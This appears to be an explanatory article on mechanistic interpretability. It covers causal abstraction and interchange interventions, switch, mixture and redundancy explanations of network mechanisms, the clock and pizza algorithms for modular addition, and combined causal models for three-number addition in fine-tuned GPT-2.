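# Describing a trained network as different algorithms on different inputs

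## What it means to say that a network runs different algorithms on different inputs

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in that arithmetic, until the outputs are right often enough, but nobody writes down the method the network uses to produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method by examining the trained network and describing its computation as an algorithm a person can follow.

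Often no single algorithm describes how a network performs a task, though researchers usually look for one. When a network adds numbers, its behavior may match one method's predictions on some sums and another's on the rest. A piecewise description accounts for this by dividing the inputs into regions and assigning a mechanism to each. The switching condition is the property of an input that determines which mechanism the network uses. Checking such a description first requires a precise definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A widely used definition, causal abstraction, entered interpretability largely through the work of Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

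### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model is an algorithm written as variables, with a rule that sets each variable from the others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the sum of three numbers x, y and z. In a slightly simplified form, their causal model has one intermediate variable, S:

S = x + y
output = S + z

On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. The model also covers interventions. If someone sets S to 9 and leaves z at 3, the output is 12, whatever x and y were.

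Those extra answers matter because outputs alone cannot distinguish one method of adding three numbers from another. Adding y and z first gives the same totals, and so does a model that maps the three numbers directly to their total without specifying any intermediate steps.

To test whether a network uses the first method, a researcher picks a place inside it, such as a group of neurons in one layer, and proposes that this place holds S. The match between variables and places is an alignment. The causal model is then a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the causal model have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general condition, which in simplified notation reads

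τ(network after intervention i) = causal model after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the state of the network into values of the causal model's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the causal model. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a translation.

Checking whether x + y can be read off from the chosen place is not enough, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a tiny network in which one internal number always equals the sum of the first two inputs, but the weight connecting that number to the output is zero. A reading test succeeds perfectly on this network even though the number has no effect on the output.

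### One interchange intervention, with numbers

Researchers don't know in advance how the network represents 9, so they can't insert that value directly. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, copies the value from another run instead. In the 2021 example, the researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activity at the chosen place. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replaces the activity at that place with the recording, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If that place holds x + y, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9. The network then adds the base input's z, which is 3, and the output should be 12.

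An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in this source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so a place that held y + z would also lead to 12. Changing the last source number from 6 to 9 separates the two hypotheses:

| What the place holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
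| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers run interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Formally, it is an average over a probability distribution of interventions. The researcher chooses that distribution, and a different choice can change the same network's score.

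Whether a network appears to implement an algorithm can depend on where in the network one looks for the algorithm's variables. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to detect whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. Their causal model has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. When they matched these variables with sets of individual neurons, the best match from an exhaustive search scored 0.60 and another scored 0.73, where chance is about 0.50. They then let an optimiser rotate the coordinates of the layer, so that a variable could correspond to a direction running across many neurons, and the score for the same network rose to 1.00. But too much freedom in the search can mislead, because the optimiser could also raise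 the score on untrained, random networks once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, though not when the layer was small.

### What a score of 70% leaves open

Suppose the accuracy is 70%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether such an analysis is mostly right or could be completely misleading. An accuracy of 70% is consistent with at least three different situations.

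The algorithm may hold without exception on some inputs and fail on the rest. If 70% of interventions succeed and success depends only on the base input, the algorithm holds on 70% of inputs. If an intervention succeeds exactly when the algorithm holds on both the base and source inputs, that share is about 84%, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7.

The algorithm may instead fit the network only approximately on all inputs. Each input then takes part in some interventions that work and some that don't, and no way of dividing the inputs improves the fit.

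The algorithm may instead be wrong and agree with the network by luck. In a task with two possible answers, a coin toss agrees half the time. Chance agreement can be even higher because many interventions are not supposed to change the answer. If the causal model predicts "no change" for 70% of the pairs, then intervening on a part of the network with no influence on the output gives exactly 70% agreement.

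An intermediate score from one experiment shows how these can blend into each other. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements is true half the time. They tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer, and got an accuracy of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which pairs interchanged successfully, they found two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. Interventions nearly always worked within a group but often failed across groups.

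The place in fact carried C. When "A and B" is false, C equals the final answer, so those inputs cannot show that the hypothesis is wrong. When "A and B" is true for both inputs, the answer is true whatever C is, so those inputs cannot show it either. A place that carried only C would agree with the hypothesis in 13 cases out of 16, or 81%, close to what Li and colleagues measured. They then gave "A and B" its own variable and found a place where the network stores it. In this case, the two clean regions came from a variable missing from the hypothesis, and one algorithm covered both.

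### The largest set without exceptions

The earliest answer to the ambiguity was to look for a set of inputs on which the abstraction never fails, instead of averaging. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tried this in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They further trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair differ in a single word, such as "flowers" for "plants", and some pairs contain "not". The algorithm they looked for in BERT works out the relation between the two words, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if the pair contains "not".

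They chose one place in the network and ran about 7 million interchange interventions there, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples. They then drew a graph in which each example is a point and a line joins two examples if the interventions match the algorithm's prediction in both directions. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other, and the abstraction holds without exception on a clique. They also required each clique to include interventions that change the output, which rules out the place with no influence.

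No efficient method is known for finding the largest clique in a graph, so they used a greedy one that removes poorly connected examples until only a clique remains. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. These are very unlikely to be due to chance, because if the interventions had random effects, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth. The largest clique was also coherent, drawing on only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, but it contained less than 4% of all examples.

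In 2021 Geiger and colleagues repeated the approach on a harder inference task with words like "every" and "no", using 1,000 examples and a million ordered pairs for each place they examined in a network. They found a sizeable clique for almost every variable in their algorithm in BERT, which was 88% accurate on the task. The cliques were much smaller in an older type of network that was 46% accurate.

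A single failed intervention disqualifies a set of inputs from being a clique. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, so if 1% of the pairs fail for incidental reasons, about 50 fail, and the hundred inputs no longer count as explained, although the algorithm predicts 99% of the results. Pîslar and colleagues call the test too rigid for this reason. A clique can also be small because the alignment is poor. On the same task as the 2020 study, the rotation method from 2023 reached an accuracy of 1.00 on a BERT model, over the whole dataset and with a variable for negation as well. It is therefore not safe to read "98 examples" as the true extent of the algorithm in BERT, and the 2020 paper warns against that reading.

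Later methods use the same graph with a less strict rule. Li and colleagues accept a set of inputs when 98% of its pairs interchange successfully. Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different causal models, and each model must reach a chosen accuracy on the inputs assigned to it.

### Switch, mixture and redundancy

The phrase "different algorithms" covers several ways a network can contain more than one mechanism for a task. Much of the evidence concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. The standard test of this claim is ablation, which means deleting a component or overwriting its activity with something uninformative.

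In a *switch*, each region of inputs has its own mechanism. For example, a network that adds two numbers might look the answer up in a memorised table if both are below ten, and otherwise add column by column.

In a *mixture*, several mechanisms act on the same input and the network combines their contributions with weights. For example, in a network that prices flats, one part might make an estimate from the floor area and another from the street, and the output might be 0.7 times the first estimate plus 0.3 times the second.

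*Redundancy* means that a network has a backup part that affects the output only when another part is removed. For example, in a network that names capital cities, one part might supply "Paris" for France, while a second part that could do the same has no effect unless someone deletes the first.

Ablation, which means deleting part of the network, has a different effect in each case. If the lookup table is deleted, the network gets small sums wrong but still gets large ones right. Deleting the floor-area estimate makes every price wrong. When the part that supplies "Paris" is deleted, the network still answers "Paris", and the part's role becomes visible only after a second deletion.

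The borders between these cases are not sharp. The weights in a mixture may depend on the input, and if they are always zero or one, the mixture is a switch. Whether a network counts as switching also depends on the level of description. Geiger and colleagues give a miniature network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, with any negative result set to zero, and the output is half their sum. The neurons hold 2, 0 and 8 for the input (5, 3), and 0, 2 and 8 for (3, 5), so the output is 5 both times. At the level of neurons, the network does the same calculation for every input, but at the level of the algorithm, it switches between outputting x₁ when x₁ is at least x₂ and outputting x₂ otherwise.

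Redundancy and mixture are also hard to tell apart in practice. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to take over after researchers ablate an earlier layer of attention heads, the components that move information between words. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single heads and ordinary text, and describes the repair as imperfect and noisy. Both results look like redundancy, with backup components becoming active after the ablation.

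Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal outright, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict. A backup that wakes up should stay flat and then rise. What they mostly saw was a straight line:

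E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 later units, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ_r, so they oppose the core signal while the model is running normally. This can look like repair when the core is deleted. If the core contributes +10 and one such unit contributes −3, the total is 7. Deleting the core also removes the unit's −3, so the total falls by 7 instead of the expected 10, and the missing 3 looks like the work of a backup. On this account, the supposed backup was already part of a mixture before the deletion, with a negative contribution. The result covers only units that the researchers selected for their connection to words like "true" and "false", plus seven heads in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, so genuine backups may exist elsewhere.

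Whether a network uses redundancy, a mixture or a switch affects what a safety test can miss. With redundancy, deleting a harmful mechanism may leave the harmful behaviour in place. With a mixture, common inputs at least exercise every mechanism that contributes to the output on those inputs. A switch is the worst case for ordinary testing, because a mechanism may run only on rare inputs. If a network uses a mechanism on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of never triggering it, and an algorithm that leaves the mechanism out can still score above 99.9%.

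## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms in one network

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, and modulo 59, 40 + 30 is 11. Interpretability researchers often train small networks on this task because they can check every possible input and the networks turn out to use mathematics that a person can write down. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks with nearly the same design solve the task by two different algorithms, and suggested that some networks combine the two. Two papers from 2025 argue instead that the networks share one algorithm.

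Most of this work uses the modulus 59. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58 and assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible answer c. Its output is the answer with the highest logit. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A network first converts each number into an embedding, which is a list of values that training sets. In many networks trained on modular addition, the embeddings form circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa:

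E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, as on a clock face. With k = 17, each number sits 17 places further round than the one before it, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it has to multiply:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

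These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. The network scores each candidate c by taking the dot product of that point with the point for c, which gives

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described the algorithm in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can multiply through attention because attention scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input.

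The pizza algorithm does without that multiplication. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between a and b:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracket is a direction, at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front of it sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, and if the factor is negative the midpoint lies on the opposite side. Doubling the angle solves both problems, since it turns half the sum into the sum and sends opposite directions to the same place. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to do it:

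|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17. A network can build an absolute value out of two ReLUs, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final score is

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The midpoints lie inside the circle, and those for the same answer fall in a pair of opposite slices, which gives the pizza algorithm its name.

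Trained networks use many more than two absolute values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a layer of 512 ReLU neurons doubles the angle. Each neuron reads the midpoint along its own direction φ, replaces a negative reading with zero, and adds a wave with phase 2φ to the logits. The directions spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

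∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

In the most closely studied network, the sum came within 3 to 5% of the integral. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled phase in two-layer networks that begin by adding the embeddings. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels across neurons because their phases are evenly spread.

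### Why a pizza fails on opposite numbers

If a and b sit opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum is. The extra factor in the pizza logit is then zero, and the circle contributes nothing to the answer. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

If a = 30 and b = 4, the answer is 34 and the difference a − b is 26. On the circle with frequency 17, the two numbers are 29 places apart out of 59, and the factor is |cos(π × 17 × 26/59)|, or about 0.03. In exact arithmetic, 34 still has the highest score on this circle, but its lead over the runners-up, 27 and 41, is 0.00015. When a and b are equal, the lead on the same circle is 0.0057. A small error anywhere in the network can erase the smaller lead.

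One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, Model A, has three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The pizza formula gives these factors for four differences:

| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

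Each circle has a different worst difference, and at that difference the other two circles still provide a signal. For 30 + 4, if the three circles count equally, the total score is 0.90 for 34 and 0.82 for the closest wrong answers, 14 and 54. This increases the lead from 0.00015 to about 0.07. This is also the hardest case, because a difference of 26 gives the smallest sum of factors (tied with 33, which is the same pair in reverse order).

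Using more circles evens this out. He and colleagues used the modulus 23, and their network learned all 11 possible frequencies. Every non-zero difference then gives the same 11 factors in a different order, so the factors always sum to about 6.8, and no pair of different numbers is harder than any other.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 pairs and kept the models that got every held-out pair right. Model A has constant attention, so it always takes equal amounts from both numbers and can't use attention to multiply. Model B has ordinary attention.

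Both networks give the right answers, so the answers can't show which algorithm a network uses. Interchange interventions are also little help if one looks only at the answer. Suppose a researcher runs a network on 30 + 4 and inserts the internal state from 17 + 17. Both sums are 34, so the answer should stay the same under either algorithm. On a clock the two states are identical, so the logit for 34 should also stay the same, but on a pizza the point moves from near the centre of the frequency-17 circle to its edge, and the logit rises. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed two metrics that use logits and gradients.

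*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to tiny changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A pizza begins by adding the embeddings, so a change to either has the same effect and the similarity is 1. For the clock formula on one circle, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B's score is therefore far below a pizza's, but also well above an ideal clock's.

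*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among inputs with the same difference, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation over all inputs. It is 0 for an ideal pizza, because the correct logit depends only on a − b. An ideal clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so the overall standard deviation is zero and the metric is undefined. In real networks the correct logits fluctuate, and if the fluctuations are unrelated to a − b, the metric is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

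Zhong and colleagues also intervened on the networks using *circle isolation*, which replaces the embeddings with a version that contains only one or a few of the circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the antipodal failure. With three circles, it got 91.4%. Model B got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not vary with a − b.

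They then checked which formula fits Model A's logits after isolation. The pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance on each circle. The clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas overlap. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81% of the variance of the other. So a good fit to the clock formula is weak evidence for a clock unless someone has also tried the pizza formula.

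### Circles that compensate for the failure

Model A has three more circles in its embeddings, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each goes with one of the main circles and places the numbers at twice the angle, so that a sits at 2wa. The midpoint of a and b on this circle already lies along the angle w(a + b), and the network doesn't need to double anything. It enters the score with a minus sign:

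accompanying logit = −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 30 + 4 at frequency 17, the accompanying circle's factor, −cos(w(a − b)), is 1.00, while the main circle's factor is 0.03. When a equals b, the accompanying circle's factor is −1, so it lowers the correct answer's score, but the main circle is strongest in this case.

These circles made little difference to the finished network. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from Model A lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Keeping only the three main circles gave 91.4%, so some smaller parts of the embedding must matter as well. Early in the training of a network with constant attention, a similar removal lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that training first forms the accompanying circles to repair the antipodal failure, and that weight decay, which favours smaller weights,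 later prunes them.

Yip and colleagues found that the same kind of compensation can make the pizza algorithm look like the clock. They also trained transformers with constant attention, which should use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fitted the full logits better, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock. The difference came from a weaker wave at twice the main frequency in most neurons, which adds a term of the same form as the accompanying logit.

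Adding the compensating term, with a weight of 0.42, to a pizza keeps the combined factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) between 0.42 and 0.72 for every difference a − b, while the pizza's own factor ranges from 0 to 1. The clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance, although the network has only averaged two embeddings and doubled angles. Clock-like outputs are therefore not enough to show that a network multiplies its inputs.

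### What "coexisting" means here

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between Model A and Model B, using an attention rate α to blend constant attention (α = 0) with ordinary attention (α = 1). Among networks of width 128 whose embeddings form circles, raising the rate changed the result from pizzas to clocks, with a clear transition in both metrics. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate. They attribute this to wider networks gaining more capacity in their linear layers, which the pizza relies on, than in their attention. After several tries at width 1,024, they obtained a network with fully ordinary attention that is a pizza by both metrics (0.995 and 0.156).

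The two algorithms do not cover everything these networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was about 6 to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

Several things can count as coexistence. The best documented is several copies of one algorithm in one network, as with Model A's three main pizzas. A clock and a pizza in the same network is a hypothesis, which Zhong and colleagues offer because the transition between the two is continuous. They suggest that some circles in such a network could act as clocks and others as pizzas. With one of each, the logit would be

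A cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + B |cos(w₂(a − b)/2)| cos(w₂(a + b − c))

where A and B are fixed strengths. Every input goes through both terms, so this is a mixture and not a switch.

The mixture depends on the input, because the pizza's share shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of its circle. For about 7% of inputs, the pizza's factor is below 0.1 and nearly all of the output comes from the clock. Any boundary between inputs where the network uses a clock and inputs where it uses a combination would be the researcher's choice. The factor changes gradually with the distance between a and b on the circle, so a threshold of 0.2 would serve as well as 0.1. The formula does predict that mistakes will collect at particular differences between a and b if someone removes the clock circle, but not if someone removes the pizza circle.

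### A common algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of the same procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem breaks a large modulus into smaller ones. Suppose an unknown number modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 10 is on both. Because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, each pair of remainders matches exactly one number modulo 91.

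Because 59 is prime, the theorem can't be used to break it up. McCracken and colleagues observe that circles still group numbers in a similar way, into sets they call approximate cosets. On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers near 34 are 20, 27, 41 and 48. A neuron tuned to this frequency that responds strongly to 34 also responds to these neighbours, but not to numbers on the far side of the circle. Other circles give 34 different neighbours, so by combining evidence from several circles, the network can identify the one number that is near the peak on all of them.

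They also estimate how many circles this takes. Suppose m frequencies are random and each contributes a clock logit. Then the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, an even chance of a lead of one tenth requires 4 circles. For a modulus a hundred times larger it requires 8. The number of frequencies that they counted in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus, in transformers of both kinds and in simpler networks without attention.

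This account unifies the two algorithms by describing them in less detail. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which remains the same algorithm when programmers write it with different data structures. They accept that quite different pizza and clock circuits could compute the same features. Their result is therefore compatible with a more detailed description in which the networks use two mechanisms.

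### Discs, tori and the missing clock

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, makes the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice and that Zhong and colleagues' own clock network looks like a pizza network internally.

Their starting point is the *simple neuron*, whose input (before the ReLU) is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both with frequency f:

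N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R), where θ_a = 2πfa/59

McCracken and colleagues had found that this formula fits most first-layer neurons well in transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and networks without attention. Each neuron has two phases, φ_L for the first number and φ_R for the second. The phases determine what neurons with the same frequency can represent together.

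If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the formula expands to

N(a, b) = cos φ × (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ × (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The 3,481 inputs fill a disc when plotted on these coordinates. If the phases are independent, the group depends on four quantities, the cosine and sine of each angle, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock would instead put all inputs with the same sum at the same point, so the inputs would form a circle.

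| Shape | Coordinates | Logit that it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (clock) | cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)) | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Disc (pizza) | cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Torus | cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) | cos(w(a + b − c)) |

The last row gives the clock's logits without the clock's multiplication. A proposition in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a layer of ReLU neurons gives the correct sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows, if the phases are independent and each neuron writes to the logits with the phase φ_L + φ_R. On average, everything except the dependence on a + b − c cancels, so opposite numbers are no harder than others.

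Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the disc and the torus are the only possibilities if the neurons are simple and the phases for a and b follow the same distribution and vary over a continuous range. Assuming the same distribution is natural because a + b equals b + a. Assuming simple neurons excludes the clock from the start, because a clock feeds its neurons waves in a + b, which cannot be split into a part for a plus a part for b. The case against the clock therefore depends on measurements.

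For the most direct measurement, they used the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they took a group of neurons that share a frequency and looked for the directions in which the group's inputs vary most. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and the inputs formed the same disc. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, rather than summed, needed four directions with about a quarter of the variation each, as expected for a torus.

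They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded the pair (a, b) to which each neuron responds most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b. In transformers with either kind of attention, most neurons peaked on or near the line a = b, while the peaks were scattered in networks with side-by-side embeddings. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the side-by-side networks. They then trained each design from 100 random starts and counted the holes in the shapes, since a disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two. The first layers of both kinds of transformer were mostly discs, and circles appeared in later layers.

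### What is left of the two-algorithm account

The disc is strong evidence against a pure clock in the first layer, and it comes from the same network that served as the example of one. But networks with constant attention do differ from those with ordinary attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over all combinations of a, b and c, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.77, more than half the distance of 1.38 between the most extreme designs they tested. For distance irrelevance, the figures were 0.21 and 1.25. They conclude that the two kinds are very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient symmetricity result. They also say, fairly, that neither metric can always identify which kind of attention a single network has.

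Their interpretation that the metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal is more convincing. On this view, constant attention keeps the phases nearly equal, while ordinary attention lets them drift apart somewhat, which moves the scores towards those of a torus even though the network doesn't multiply angles.

Ordinary attention does seem to multiply a little. Some first-layer neurons in those transformers respond to a simple wave plus a second wave that depends on a + b, as the clock algorithm would require. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak non-linearity, too weak to produce the second wave in every neuron. These neurons might explain why Model B was equally accurate at every value of a − b when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one circle. If the model used only a disc, it should have failed at some differences, as Model A did, so the result still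 needs an explanation.

A high distance irrelevance does not establish a clock, because a torus would score just as high. Sager and colleagues still use the metric as a test in work from November 2026. They trained networks with many different learning rules, using modulus 31 and placing the two inputs side by side, and every network in their main comparison scored between 0.976 and 0.990. They conclude that none of these networks is a pizza. A second check supports this, because adding the pizza formula to their fit improved it by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza. These results rule out the pizza but not the torus, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that also receive their inputs side by side.

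The hybrid of clock circles and pizza circles is thus the least supported part of the 2023 account. The measurements better fit a network with several discs, each unreliable for different values of a − b, and, where attention can vary, a small contribution from neurons that respond directly to a + b. Such a network would still be a mixture whose weights depend on a − b, but its main components would be copies of one algorithm at different frequencies.

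## Adding three numbers in GPT-2: assigning inputs to different causal models

The studies of modular addition began with a formula and measured how well it fitted a whole network. For ordinary addition, Pîslar and colleagues listed several simple causal models in advance, tested each one inside the network, and then tried to assign every input to a model that fitted it.

The network is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10. Prompts have the form "X+Y+Z=", and the fine-tuned network answers all 1,000 possible prompts correctly. It was trained on 2,560 examples, and that many random draws would include about 92% of the possible prompts, so the perfect score doesn't prove that the network learned a general method of addition.

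### Seven candidates and twelve layers

Each candidate causal model has one intermediate variable, P, which holds one of the numbers or a sum:

| Causal models | Example of P | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | P = X | P + Y + Z |
| XY, YZ, XZ | P = X + Y | P + Z |
| XYZ | P = X + Y + Z | P |

The last one is the *trivial model*. Intervening on its P replaces the base input's answer with the source input's answer, so this model doesn't describe how the network computes the answer.

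Pîslar and colleagues used the rotation method from 2023 to look for P in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. They searched all six tokens of the prompt together, which gives 6 × 768 = 4,608 values, and let P occupy up to 256 directions among them. Limits of 64 and 128 gave similar results.

Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately, as expected if the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the trivial model still fitted. In between, every other model had an intermediate interchange intervention accuracy, with XY and Z ahead of the rest. They suggest that XY scores higher than YZ and XZ because GPT-2 can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. When it processes Y, it can use X but not Z.

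The paper concludes that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. Intermediate averages alone don't establish this, so the evidence has to come from dividing the inputs.

### Combined causal models

A *combined causal model* joins several causal models that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. Suppose the models are M₁ to M_k. The researcher divides the inputs into regions Δ₁ to Δ_k, so that every input belongs to exactly one region. The combined model keeps all the intermediate variables, and a variable V that comes from M_j follows the rule

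V = the value that M_j gives it, if the input is in Δ_j
V = ∅, if the input is in any other region

where ∅ is a null value that marks the variable as inactive. The output follows M_j's rule whenever the input is in Δ_j.

To illustrate the definition, Pîslar and colleagues divide the 1,000 inputs by the size of X:

| Region | Active variable | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at most 3 | P_XY = X + Y | P_XY + Z | (2, 5, 4): 7 + 4 = 11 |
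| X from 4 to 6 | P_YZ = Y + Z | X + P_YZ | (5, 5, 4): 5 + 9 = 14 |
| X above 6 | P_XYZ = X + Y + Z | P_XYZ | (8, 5, 4): 17 |

This partition is a made-up example, not a finding that GPT-2 changes its order of addition when X reaches 4 or 7.

Within each region, the combined model predicts the same intervention results as the causal model assigned to that region. If the base is (2, 5, 4) and the source is (1, 8, 9), copying P_XY from the source should give 9 + 4 = 13. If the base is (5, 5, 4) and the source is (4, 1, 2), copying P_YZ from the source should give 5 + 3 = 8. The combined model therefore switches sharply between causal models at the region boundaries. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later drew on the idea but used a weighted mixture to model how language models retrieve paired names and objects.

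### Trading strength for accuracy

Anyone can reach perfect accuracy by assigning every input to the trivial model, but the result explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure *strength*, the share of inputs assigned to some other model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

In the illustration, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, so the strength is 0.6. Assigning every input to XY would raise the strength to 1, but the accuracy at layer 7 would then be below 100%. Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum accuracy λ and look for the strongest combined model that meets it.

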